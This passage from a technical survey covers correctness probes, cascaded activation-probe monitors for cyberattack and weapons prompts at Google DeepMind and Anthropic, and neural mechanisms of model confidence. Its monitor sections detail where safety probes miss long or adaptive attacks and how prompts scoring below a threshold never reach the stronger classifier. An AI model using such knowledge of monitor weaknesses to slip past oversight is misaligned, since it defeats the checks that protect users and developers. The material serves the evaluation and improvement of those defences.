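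Campos and colleagues found that after a change of language, the AUROC for program correctness was between 0.67 and 0.81 for all methods, but only between 0.58 and 0.64 when comparing programs for the same problem. Without a change of language, a probe that read Qwen3-Coder's hidden state at the end of the problem, before the model had written any code, scored 0.891, while a probe with access to the finished program scored 0.886. A probe that reads only the problem can help decide which problems need extra testing, but it can't choose the best of several programs for one problem.

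Difficulty could also explain some of the failures reported by Azizian and colleagues. A probe for school mathematics might learn that the model tends to get problems with many steps wrong, which wouldn't help with questions about biology. Their probes would then point in different directions even if the model had a general signal of truth that they had missed.

Campos and colleagues tried to get closer to the right signal by finding a part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. They took the hidden states of two programs, h_b and h_s, and replaced h_b with

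h_b + RRᵀ(h_s − h_b)

Here R picks out six directions, and training adjusts them so that this replacement makes the model give program b the verdict it would have given program s. On Qwen3-Coder, the score of a probe that uses only those six directions fell from 0.758 to 0.728 when the language changed, a much smaller drop than the ordinary probe's. Random sets of six directions scored 0.48 to 0.61, so using fewer dimensions does not explain the improvement.

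The advantage did not hold for gpt-oss. In the layers where the replacement produced the intended verdict 91 to 95% of the time, a probe on the six directions scored only 0.52 to 0.58 after the change of language. Those directions control the model's verdict on a program but contain little information about whether it is right.

### The model's own judgement as a confound

Models usually judge their own answers accurately, so a probe trained to detect correctness may instead learn to detect the model's judgement. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separates the two using cases where they conflict. If a model wrongly answers 197 to "What is 14 × 14?" and then judges that answer correct, a probe for correctness should give the answer a low score and a probe for self-judgement should give it a high one.

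Lu had four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answer questions about mathematics and film actors. Each model answered each question eight times, and Lu kept one right and one wrong answer per question, so a question's difficulty could not predict which answer was right. Lu saved the hidden state at the end of each answer, then asked the model whether it believed the answer, and kept only pairs where the model was confident in both judgements.

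The simplest probe used the mean-shift direction, which here points from wrong answers to right ones. Lu found this direction on one subject and tested it on conflicting cases from the other, meaning wrong answers that the model endorsed and right answers that it rejected. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the direction tended to rank the wrong answers above the right ones, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874 for this reversed ranking.

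Lu then estimated the two signals separately. Let μ be the average hidden state of a group, with R and W for right and wrong answers, and E and J for endorsed and rejected ones. The correctness direction t and the self-judgement direction s are

t = ½[(μ_RE − μ_WE) + (μ_RJ − μ_WJ)]

s = ½[(μ_RE − μ_RJ) + (μ_WE − μ_WJ)]

On the conflicting cases from the other subject, s predicted the model's judgement with AUROCs of 0.572 to 0.928, while the direction t predicted correctness with AUROCs of only 0.167 to 0.441. Differences in answer length or answer probability did not explain the gap.

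A score below 0.5 does not mean that information about correctness is missing. The formulas imply that μ_RJ − μ_WE = t − s, so the average advantage of right answers along t in the conflicting cases is

t · (t − s) = ‖t‖² − t · s

This is negative whenever t overlaps strongly with a larger s. Removing t's component along s would leave a direction t′ with t′ · s = 0. The advantage along t′ would be ‖t′‖², which can't be negative on the data used to fit t′. Testing whether t′ transfers to a new subject would show whether the models have a signal of correctness beyond their own opinion.

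Lu's result still matters for catching errors, because a probe that follows the model's judgement will miss answers that the model is wrongly sure of. Repeated sampling tends to miss those too. Lu's result also fits Kossen and colleagues' explanation of why semantic entropy probes did better than accuracy probes on new tasks.

### What training on varied data gains

Training a probe on several tasks helps much more when the target task is one of them. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven tasks was only slightly worse than seven specialised probes. When they left out the target task, AUROC dropped substantially, and a more complex design with 16 small networks did no better than a linear probe.

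The probe trained on all seven tasks need not have found anything the tasks have in common. Azizian and colleagues got about the same performance by adding the weights of the separate probes. If θ₁ and θ₂ are probes for two tasks, their sum gives a hidden state h the score

(θ₁ + θ₂) · h = θ₁ · h + θ₂ · h

When the last term varies little among answers to the first task, it barely changes their ranking. One vector can therefore hold several unrelated probes.

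Other results are more encouraging. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) covers definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths, as well as several kinds of lying. Probes transferred poorly between some pairs of these domains, but training on all of them together gave strong performance. The jointly trained probe could again be a sum of separate probes, but experiments that erase particular directions from the hidden states suggest that some directions serve all domains, some serve a few and some serve only one. Poulis and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Junteng Liu and colleagues in which training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer to other tasks, so six training tasks may be too few.

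### Is there a general signal of truth?

The arithmetic probe worked so well on cities that the strictest version of the claim that no general signal exists is hard to maintain. But this transfer doesn't show that the shared signal represents truth. It could represent the model's own judgement, which agrees with the truth on easy statements and which Lu found to be the part that transfers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that models have both general and specific signals, and that a probe's training data affects which it finds. It also found that the specific directions were more effective at changing a model's behaviour, which suggests that the general ones, even if real, may have less influence on what the model does.

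A decisive experiment would use training data in which right and wrong answers differ only in correctness. The model would generate one right and one wrong answer to each question, and it would endorse half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. Researchers would also balance length, prompt wording and negation across the two groups. They would train a probe on all but one of dozens of such tasks, test it on the remaining task, and compare it with a probe trained on that task under the same conditions.

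If the general probe performed nearly as well as the specialised one, there would be a general signal that earlier probes had failed to separate from something else. If the specialised probe worked well and the general one stayed near chance, the signals would be separate. If both failed, the model probably would not represent the correctness of those answers in a form a linear probe can find, and more varied training data would not help.

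## How can a cheap monitor pass doubtful cases to a larger model?

A probe that fails on some inputs, as truth probes do on new tasks, can still be useful as the first stage of a cascade. In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute decides the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a more capable model that uses more. This combines a tool from interpretability, the probe, with a measure of uncertainty, and it has to work on inputs unlike the probe's training data.

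In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested cascades at Google DeepMind, and their findings informed the probes that Google runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. Their probes are meant to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to identify because security staff and students ask very similar questions for legitimate reasons, such as how a well-known data breach happened.

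### Why averaging loses a short signal

The probe reads the hidden state of every token in a prompt, at a layer halfway through the monitored model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest design scores each token's hidden state xⱼ with a weight vector w and averages over the n tokens:

f = (1/n) ∑ w·xⱼ

Suppose a harmful request has ten tokens that score 8, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags a prompt when the average is above zero. In a prompt of 40 tokens, the average is (80 − 30) / 40 = 1.25, so the probe flags it. If the same request is inside 10,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average is (80 − 9,990) / 10,000 = −0.99, while the code alone would average −1. No threshold can reliably separate averages this close, because the averages of harmless prompts differ from each other by much more.

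Taking the highest token score instead of the average gives 8 for a prompt of any length. However, a longer prompt is more likely to contain a harmless token that scores 8 by accident. If one harmless token in 100,000 does so, a 40-token prompt has a 0.04% chance of containing one, and a 900,000-token prompt almost certainly contains one.

As a compromise, the probe can use a rolling window, averaging the scores of each run of ten consecutive tokens and taking the highest average. The harmful request still scores 8, but a lone misleading token scores only (8 − 9) / 10 = −0.1. An older fix, the exponential moving average, adds half of each token's score to half of the previous running average. It gives the lone token 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, which would set off a false alarm.

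The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected refines the rolling window. It first passes each hidden state through a small neural network, then computes a weighted average in each window:

v̄ₜ = ∑ αⱼvⱼ / ∑ αⱼ

The sums run over the ten tokens ending at token t. vⱼ is the score of token j, and αⱼ is a learned weight that lets the probe give filler words less weight. The probe has ten heads, each with its own set of scores and weights. An ordinary attention probe uses the same kind of weights but averages over the whole prompt.

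Kramár and colleagues trained nearly all their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on several kinds of input, including prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of code.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 1.05% | 6.18% |
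| Linear probe, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 1.01% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.53% |
| Probe using the maximum | 0.4% | 7.76% | 0.3% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-window probe (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 0.7% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 0.6% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.06% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.04% |

In the results, as in the example, averages miss long attacks, while the maximum and the moving average catch them but flag many harmless prompts. The table in Kramár and colleagues' paper shows that the attention probe flags too few long prompts, although they describe it as flagging too many. Training the probe on long prompts fixed the problem but took 22 times as much compute.

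The overall error is a weighted average over nine test sets. Kramár and colleagues give a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions, and 5 to missed attacks. However, the reported totals match the individual error rates only if missed attacks have a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, the selected probe's error would be about 4.2% and Flash's about 3.1%, which would put the probe further behind Flash. A variant of the probe had an error of 2.50%, higher than the errors of both Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%), although Kramár and colleagues state that this variant outperforms all the language models they tested.

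Averaging across tokens is a reasonable choice when the signal runs through the whole text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as those seeking medical advice. Their texts had at most 4,000 tokens, and whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its context. Plain and weighted averages worked best, while maximum-based probes did worse on most datasets. Single words could still cause errors in a weighted-average probe, which rated a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency".

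### Two thresholds

The cascade in the Gemini study has two thresholds. A prompt passes if the probe's score is below the lower one, and the probe flags it if the score is above the upper one. Between the two, a language model reads the prompt and decides. The average cost per prompt is

C = c_probe + d × c_model

where d is the share of prompts that the probe defers to the model. According to Kramár and colleagues, their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model. Deferring 2% of prompts therefore costs at most 0.0001 + 0.02 = 0.0201 of what the model would cost on every prompt, or about a fiftieth.

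They report that a cascade with Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about that cost. Their main figure shows the lowest error with 8% of prompts deferred, but an appendix gives about 3%. By the formula, deferring these shares would cost about a twelfth and a thirty-third of the full price, assuming that deferred prompts are of average length.

It may seem odd that adding a weaker classifier can improve on Flash. The method for choosing the thresholds shows how this can happen. It starts by deferring every prompt, then hands prompts over to the probe from both ends of the score range. When the probe takes over the k lowest-scoring prompts and passes them all, the error changes by

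L(k) = ∑ (ℓ_probe − ℓ_model)

where each ℓ is the weighted cost of a mistake on one prompt, or zero if there is none. L(k) is negative if Flash would have wrongly flagged enough of those prompts. In principle, an ideal reader of the prompt would never need the probe, since *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) proves that a hidden state adds no information to the text from which the model computed it. But real language models make mistakes, and the probe makes different ones.

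### Error bars and random seeds

The evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash is weak. Most of the 95% intervals overlap, and Kramár and colleagues call them wide and advise caution about the apparent order of the methods. The intervals also measure different things. Those for probes include the variation from retraining with new random seeds but not the uncertainty from a limited test set, which is all that the interval for Flash includes.

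For the cascade, Kramár and colleagues combine the two, using the approximation

cascade error ≈ (1 − d) × probe error + d × model error

This would be right if the probe deferred prompts at random. It gives a value between the probe's error and the larger model's error, so it can't describe a cascade that does better than both. The large saving in compute is much better supported than the gain in accuracy.

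Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design with 100 seeds, which set the initial weights, and kept the seed with the lowest error on separate validation data. This made little difference for the selected probe, whose test error was 2.7% with the median seed and 2.6% with the chosen one. The best seed on the test data reached 2.2%, but nobody could have identified it in advance. One design that took a maximum was much less stable across seeds, and choosing the seed reduced its error from 7.6% to 4.5%.

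The selected probe beat the ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6% of simulated repeats of the whole procedure. It beat a design from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, in only 51%. The rolling window is therefore an improvement over the ordinary attention probe, though other designs may be equally good.

### Is a doubtful score a calibrated one?

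The cascade treats a case as doubtful when its score falls between the thresholds. Like selective answering, it only needs the scores to rank cases usefully. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds by counting errors on validation data, so a score of 0.7 doesn't have to correspond to a 70% chance of an attack.

Read as probabilities, the probe's scores overstate the chance that a prompt is harmful, because attacks are far rarer in use than in training. Suppose that half the training prompts are harmful and that the probe is perfectly calibrated on them. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that a training prompt is harmful. If only one prompt in 1,000 is harmful in use, and nothing else changes, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, or a chance of about 0.9%.

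McKenzie and colleagues checked their probes' calibration and found that the probes mostly scored conversations too low. They therefore treated conversations with scores closest to the median, rather than to 0.5, as the most doubtful and sent those to a larger language model. This rule makes sense on their test sets, where half the conversations were high-stakes. In ordinary traffic, the median conversation would be clearly harmless, so the rule would send easy cases to the larger model. McKenzie and colleagues say they would not recommend it for deployment.

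Even a good ranking is not enough if the scores shift after the thresholds are set. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* separates whether there are enough data to certify a threshold from whether those data resemble the data in use. If none of m independent harmless prompts sets off an alarm, we can be 95% confident only that the false-alarm rate is below about 3/m. Certifying a rate of 0.05% therefore takes about 6,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms. More data of the same kind would not show that the threshold still works when the traffic changes.

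### Predicting when the larger model will help

Even a perfectly calibrated probe would not show whether the larger model can do any better. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, therefore trained a second probe to predict the benefit of deferring:

v(x, y) = P_model(y | x) − P_probe(y | x)

Here y is the correct label for input x, and each P is the probability that the larger model or the first probe assigns to y. A positive v means that the larger model's score is closer to the truth.

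One of their examples is a routine report on a wrist scan. The first probe correctly gave it a low score of 0.051, but the larger model rated it high-stakes with near certainty, so v was −0.95. McKenzie and colleagues' rule would have deferred this case because 0.051 was close to the median. In another example, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The first probe rated this low-stakes with high confidence, and the larger model rated it high-stakes with high confidence. The median rule would have kept the first probe's wrong answer, but the second probe deferred the case.

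On four of McKenzie and colleagues' datasets, when at most 35% of cases could be deferred, the new method raised AUROC by 0.040 and accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the median rule. But the second probe's training data included 1,380 labelled examples from those datasets, while the first probe was trained only on synthetic conversations. McKenzie and colleagues had found that as few as 32 examples from a new setting noticeably improve a probe, so some of the gain may come from the extra data. A fairer test would also retrain the first probe on the 1,380 examples.

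Pona and colleagues' method can also decide on each input as it arrives, whereas the median rule needs a batch. Their method sets the threshold so that, with 90% confidence, the share of inputs it defers stays within the limit. This guarantee holds only while new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data, as with conformal prediction.

### Anthropic's monitors

The moving-average probe comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested it in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) on detecting prompts that seek information about biological weapons. A probe that averaged over the prompt did worse than a separate classifier using 0.6% of the main model's compute. The moving-average probe did better than a classifier using 2% of that compute and worse than one using 9%.

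Their cascade has only one threshold, and everything that scores above it goes to the larger classifier. A false alarm by the probe therefore uses some extra computation but doesn't block a user. With the moving-average probe as the first stage, the cascade reduced computation more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance, although the computation figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential.

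*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version was a cascade without probes, in which the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. By the formula above, the cascade used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second classifier on all traffic. The first classifier accounted for 77% of that, so it was the obvious part to replace.

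Putting a probe there that needs almost no computation would reduce 0.43 to about 0.10, just over a fourfold reduction. The final system achieved an eightfold reduction, so other changes must have contributed. Its second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier because the two tend to pick up different signals. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's first generation of classifiers, and used a fortieth of the computation needed to run one large classifier on everything. These figures come from the January 2026 version of the paper. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a refusal rate of 0.036% and a 5.4-fold reduction in computation, which matches the cascade without probes. A summary on Anthropic's website, *next generation constitutional classifiers*, gives the extra computation as about 1%, down from 23.7%.

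McKenzie and colleagues' results show why a probe is better as a first stage than as the only monitor. Their best probe reached a mean AUROC of 0.916 with about a millionth of the compute of a medium-sized language model. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, it caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model caught 55%. In a cascade, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model run on only 40% of the conversations did as well as the same model run on all of them.

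### Attackers who adapt

Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. On a set of automatically generated attacks, the selected probe missed 42.46% and Flash missed 20.65%. Deferral can't correct a miss if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, because the language model never receives the prompt. Lowering that threshold would catch more attacks but also defer more harmless prompts, which would raise the cost. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues gave the same warning about adaptive attacks on their own cascade, which they had not tested against people attacking it directly.

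Anthropic's later system did face such a test. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no participant found a single approach that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions, although outside experts had done so against the cascade without probes. This is more encouraging than Google DeepMind's result, but the Gemini study counts every harmful prompt that gets past the monitor, while Anthropic's headline result counts only approaches that work on all eight questions, which are much harder to find.

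## What inside a model sets its confidence?

A model's confidence can mean the probability it assigns to its answer or the figure it outputs when prompted for its confidence. To find out what sets either one, researchers have to change part of the network and measure whether the confidence changes too. A probe can detect likely errors without showing what sets the confidence.

### How entropy neurons flatten the output

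A neuron is one of the thousands of units inside a layer. It adds n × w to the hidden state x, where n is its activation, which depends on the text, and w is its fixed vector of output weights.

After the last layer, a normalisation step subtracts the mean m of the hidden state's components and divides by their standard deviation s. A matrix U then turns the result into one raw score per token:

z = U(x − m) / s

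The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total.

Most neurons in the last layer raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. Katz and Belinkov, and later Gurnee and colleagues, found a few in GPT-2 that barely favoured any token despite having very large output weights. Training penalises large weights, so these neurons probably have some function. Gurnee and colleagues called them *entropy neurons*, and Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how they act.

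The matrix U almost ignores some directions. In GPT-2 Small, whose hidden states have 768 numbers, it barely responds to about a dozen directions, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely along those. Their contribution therefore adds almost nothing to any token's score. But it does make the hidden state longer, which raises the standard deviation from s to s′, and the normalisation then shrinks every score by the same factor:

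z′ ≈ (s / s′) z

Suppose the scores for "Paris", "London" and "Rome" are 4, 2 and 0, which gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. If an entropy neuron doubles the standard deviation, the scores become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83 nats, but "Paris" is still the most likely. Doubling the temperature would have the same effect. When the neuron is less active, the standard deviation is smaller and the distribution is sharper.

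To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in prediction loss, once with the normalisation free to adjust and once with its scale held fixed. Fixing the scale removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons, and nearly all of it in some cases, but made little difference for 100 random neurons. The team found entropy neurons in several model families, in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

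Training might keep such neurons because they reduce the loss from confident mistakes. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. In the example, flattening the distribution raises the loss from 0.14 to 0.41 if "Paris" is right, but lowers it from 4.14 to 2.41 if "Rome" is right. On ordinary web text, one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small slightly increases the loss where the model is right and prevents very large losses where the model is confidently wrong.

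### Token frequency and repeated text

*Token-frequency neurons* directly raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. Guessing by frequency is sensible when a model has little other information, and Stolfo and colleagues found that high-entropy predictions are closer to overall token frequencies. They used Pythia 410M for this because its training text is public.

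The model predicts common tokens more often than they occur, so one of its token-frequency neurons moves predictions towards the actual token frequencies by suppressing common tokens. Unlike an entropy neuron, a token-frequency neuron can change which token ranks first, because it shifts different tokens by different amounts.

These mechanisms are clearest in repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each immediately repeated. The model's loss and entropy fell in the second copy, where it could predict each token by copying from the first. This copying depends on *induction heads*, components that look back to an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it.

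Several entropy neurons changed their activity in the second copy. When the researchers capped one of them at its average level from the first copy, the entropy fell by up to a further 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. Disabling three induction heads brought the neuron's activation close to its level in the first copy, so these heads help activate it.

This experiment traces a change in confidence from its cause to its effect on the output, but it only covers the model's confidence in the next token. A model can copy a false sentence as easily as a true one, so the experiment can't show whether the model's confidence reflects the truth of its answer.

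### Do answers and uncertainty depend on the same layers?

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the parts of a network that produce right answers also produce its uncertainty. They tested eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters on five datasets, mostly of factual questions. To measure uncertainty, they trained a probe to predict what share of 32 sampled answers would be right, using the last layer's hidden state at the end of the question.

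Their first method was causal tracing, which runs the model three times on one question, such as "What is the owner of Google Street View?" The first run is normal. In the second, the researchers replace the vectors for "Google Street View" with zeros, which removes the subject of the question. In the third, they do the same but restore the hidden state from the normal run at one layer and one token. If this brings back the answer, that location carries information the answer depends on.

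If answers and uncertainty share circuits, a restoration should affect both in the same proportion. For instance, one that brings the probability of the right answer halfway back to normal should also bring the probe's output halfway back. Across 100 questions, this rule explained more than 60% of the variation in most cases.

However, Teplica and colleagues left out questions where the model gave the right token a probability of 5% or less. This excludes cases where the model is confidently wrong, which are the cases where accuracy and confidence differ most. Even among the remaining questions, accuracy and confidence sometimes moved in opposite directions. In the example, restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's confidence but made the correct answer, "Google", less likely. The same often happened when the answer appeared in the question.

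They also removed whole layer components by setting their output to zero. The size of the change in the probe's output predicted the loss of accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but in the median case it explained only 33% of the variation. When they removed random sets of components together, the components that mattered for accuracy also tended to matter for the probe.

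Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because the probe was trained to predict accuracy and takes its input from the end of the network. Teplica and colleagues also acknowledge that removing an early or late layer can damage a model's general ability to produce coherent text. In that case, a fall in both measures would be weak evidence of how the model handles a particular question.

### Sorting features by confidence and correctness

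A layer holds thousands of features, so removing a whole layer can't show whether the same features carry both uncertainty and correctness. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, used published sparse autoencoders to separate the features in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave each model about 7,000 MMLU questions and measured the entropy of the probabilities it assigned to the four options. They counted the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and left out the middle half.

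Patel and colleagues then compared each feature's activity when the model is confident and right with its activity in two other cases. Uncertainty features are more active when the model is uncertain and right, and incorrectness features are more active when it is confident and wrong. They call features that meet both definitions *confounded*. To suppress a feature, they subtracted its contribution from the hidden state at the last token and let the model continue.

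| Features linked to | Llama | Gemma | Effect of suppression on Llama's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | 7,766 | Down by up to 10.2 points for a single feature |
| Incorrectness only | 255 | 3,778 | Average change of −0.03 points per feature |
| Both (confounded) | 102 | 934 | Up by 1.1 points for 55 selected features together |

Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty features are essential, incorrectness features do nothing and confounded features are harmful, but these results come from different procedures. The 55 confounded features were selected from 102 because suppressing each one alone lowered entropy without lowering accuracy. When Patel and colleagues screened 160 uncertainty features in the same way and suppressed the 63 that passed, accuracy hardly changed and entropy fell by 0.38. At least some of the contrast between "essential" and "harmful" therefore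 comes from how the features were selected.

On questions not used to select the features, suppressing the 55 features raised Llama's accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut its average entropy by 75%, from 0.824 to 0.205. Suppressing random features that passed the same screen changed almost nothing, so the large fall in entropy is specific to this group. Llama's accuracy gain is small but probably real, since suppressing features chosen on one benchmark raised accuracy on another by 0.7 to 0.8 points in all three tests. For Gemma, entropy fell by 47% and accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, or about 14 of 7,021 questions.

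The confounded features can also help a system decide when to answer. A classifier that used just three of them, from layer 18 of Llama's 32 layers, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787. Llama's accuracy was 62% on all questions, but 81% on the 53% of questions that the classifier gave at least a 60% chance of being answered correctly. Offering Llama "I don't know" as a fifth option was much less effective, because it still answered 91% of the questions and got only 64% of those right.

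The comparison with "I don't know" overstates how good the classifier is. Plain entropy over the four options scored 0.805, slightly higher than the classifier, and it needs no sparse autoencoder or training. The features' practical advantage is that they are available about halfway through the network, so a system could decline a question before computing the remaining layers.

The grouping of features is less secure than the large fall in entropy. When the questions were split at the median, instead of comparing only the top and bottom quarters, just 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features stayed in their group, compared with 90% of its confounded features. Most of the rest of the incorrectness features became confounded, because the larger groups of questions provided enough data to detect a link to uncertainty as well. Features labelled "incorrectness only" may therefore often be linked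 to uncertainty too, but with too little data to show it.

Patel and colleagues also tested thousands of features at a 5% significance level without correcting for the number of tests. At that level, 1,000 features with no link to either property would produce about 50 false positives in each comparison. This could be one reason why incorrectness features predict correctness no better than chance and have so little effect when suppressed. All the questions were multiple-choice, and features that have no effect on such questions may still matter when a model writes a longer answer.

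### Same layers, different features

The two studies' findings of "shared circuits" and "distinct features" can both be true. Suppose one layer holds two features, one that helps the model retrieve the right answer and one that makes its probabilities more even. Removing the layer would change both accuracy and confidence, while suppressing only the second feature could change confidence without changing the answer. Patel and colleagues found that all three of their groups were strongest in the last third of the network, as one would expect if different signals share a location.

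The studies also measure uncertainty differently. Teplica and colleagues use a probe's prediction of accuracy, while Patel and colleagues use the entropy of the model's own probabilities. When a model is confidently wrong, its entropy is low, but a good probe would still predict a wrong answer. Researchers could test whether this difference explains the apparent conflict by suppressing each group of features and recording accuracy, entropy and the probe's output on the same questions. If suppressing uncertainty features changed the entropy but not the probe's prediction, much of the conflict would come from the two definitions.

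### Familiar names and rival features

Some features seem to affect confidence more specifically, by encoding whether the model recognises the person or thing in a question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues describe such features in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025). Patel and colleagues report that Ferrando and Obeso's team found the features in Gemma-2 with sparse autoencoders, and that steering them could induce or suppress hallucinations.

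This suggests that a model could be confident but wrong if it recognises a name without having the relevant fact. For example, a model with old training data would recognise Messi, which might make it more likely to answer, but it would name the wrong club.

In *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Harshavardhan (2026) studies pairs of features instead of single ones. Two features are rivals if one tends to be active on prompts where the other is not. Harshavardhan hypothesizes that an uncertain model activates several competing answers, which suppress each other, and tests this on Gemma-2-2B with 200 questions that drew varied answers and 200 that drew consistent ones.

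Rivalry was significantly stronger for the first set at two of the 13 layers tested, layers 0 and 12. The reported significance is probably exaggerated because the feature pairs are far from independent. A set of 300 features yields 44,850 pairs, but they all come from the same 200 prompts, and many share a feature.

Steering gives only modest support for the idea that rivalry affects the output. Harshavardhan moved hidden states along the difference between two rival features, which changed 20% of outputs, compared with 14% for a random direction. Any change in the output counted, so the test doesn't show that the model became more or less confident. The test also used layer 10, which was not one of the two layers with a significant difference. A rivalry score for single prompts predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.689, well below the 0.808 for the model's top-token probability. The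 study used one small model and 400 questions, so feature rivalry is still a hypothesis.

### Where stated confidence comes from

When a user asks a model how sure it is, the model might assess its answer at that moment or retrieve an assessment it has already made. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for retrieval, mainly in Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The prompt contains a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request to rate the answer. The hidden state at the line break can depend only on earlier text, so it can't contain information about the request.

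Steering the hidden state at the line break raised or lowered the confidence the model later stated, while steering at the next token had no effect. In a swap experiment, Kumaran and colleagues took the hidden state at the line break from a question with low stated confidence and inserted it into one with high stated confidence. The model then stated lower confidence, although the question and answer had not changed. Swaps between two high-confidence questions had a much smaller effect.

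Kumaran and colleagues also blocked connections between tokens. With a short prompt, about 21% of ratings changed when they blocked the connection from the line break to the position that outputs the rating. Only about 10% changed when they blocked the connections from the question and answer to that position, no more than in a control. With a longer prompt, blocking the connection from the line break made no difference, and they suggest that the information then travels through the tokens in between.

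Stated confidence also reflects more than token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. However, stated confidence predicted correctness less well (AUROC 0.71) than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens did (0.75).

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) investigated why stated confidence often differs from accuracy. They trained one probe on Qwen2.5-7B to predict how often the model answers a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it states. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity that stayed below 0.04. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains a good estimate of its accuracy but fails to use it when stating its confidence.

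The relationship depends on how one measures it. When Miao and Ungar used differences between average hidden states instead of probe weights, the similarity was +0.26 with a prompt that asked only for confidence and −0.63 with one that also asked the model to solve the problem. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. But they describe taking the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so the cause may be the wording of the request.

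Steering a model along the direction for stated confidence changes the confidence it states. On mathematics problems, this moved Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question and steered the stated confidence towards it. This reduced the calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral-7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen.

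These are large improvements, but the information comes entirely from the probe. A developer could show users the probe's estimate directly instead of steering the model. The model also solved the problem and stated its confidence in separate runs. When it did both in the same run, stronger steering made its answers less accurate.

In *U-Space* (October 2026), Braun, Loose and colleagues try to identify the kind of doubt in a model as well as its strength. They start from words that express doubt or certainty and work backwards through the network to find the hidden-state directions that make those words more likely. They sort the directions into ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty, which could help a system choose the right remedy. They also report that steering along these directions can make a model answer simple questions hesitantly.

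### Lower entropy without better answers

Lowering a model's entropy doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. For example, making an entropy neuron less active lowers the entropy, but if the model always picks the most probable token, its answers stay almost exactly the same.

Other interventions change the answers and can make them worse. When Patel and colleagues selected confounded features only for their effect on entropy, 86 features passed, compared with 55 under a more careful selection. Suppressing the 86 lowered Llama's average entropy by 0.60, almost the same as the 0.62 from suppressing the 55. But accuracy fell by 10.8 points instead of rising by 1.1, because the model had moved probability towards wrong options.

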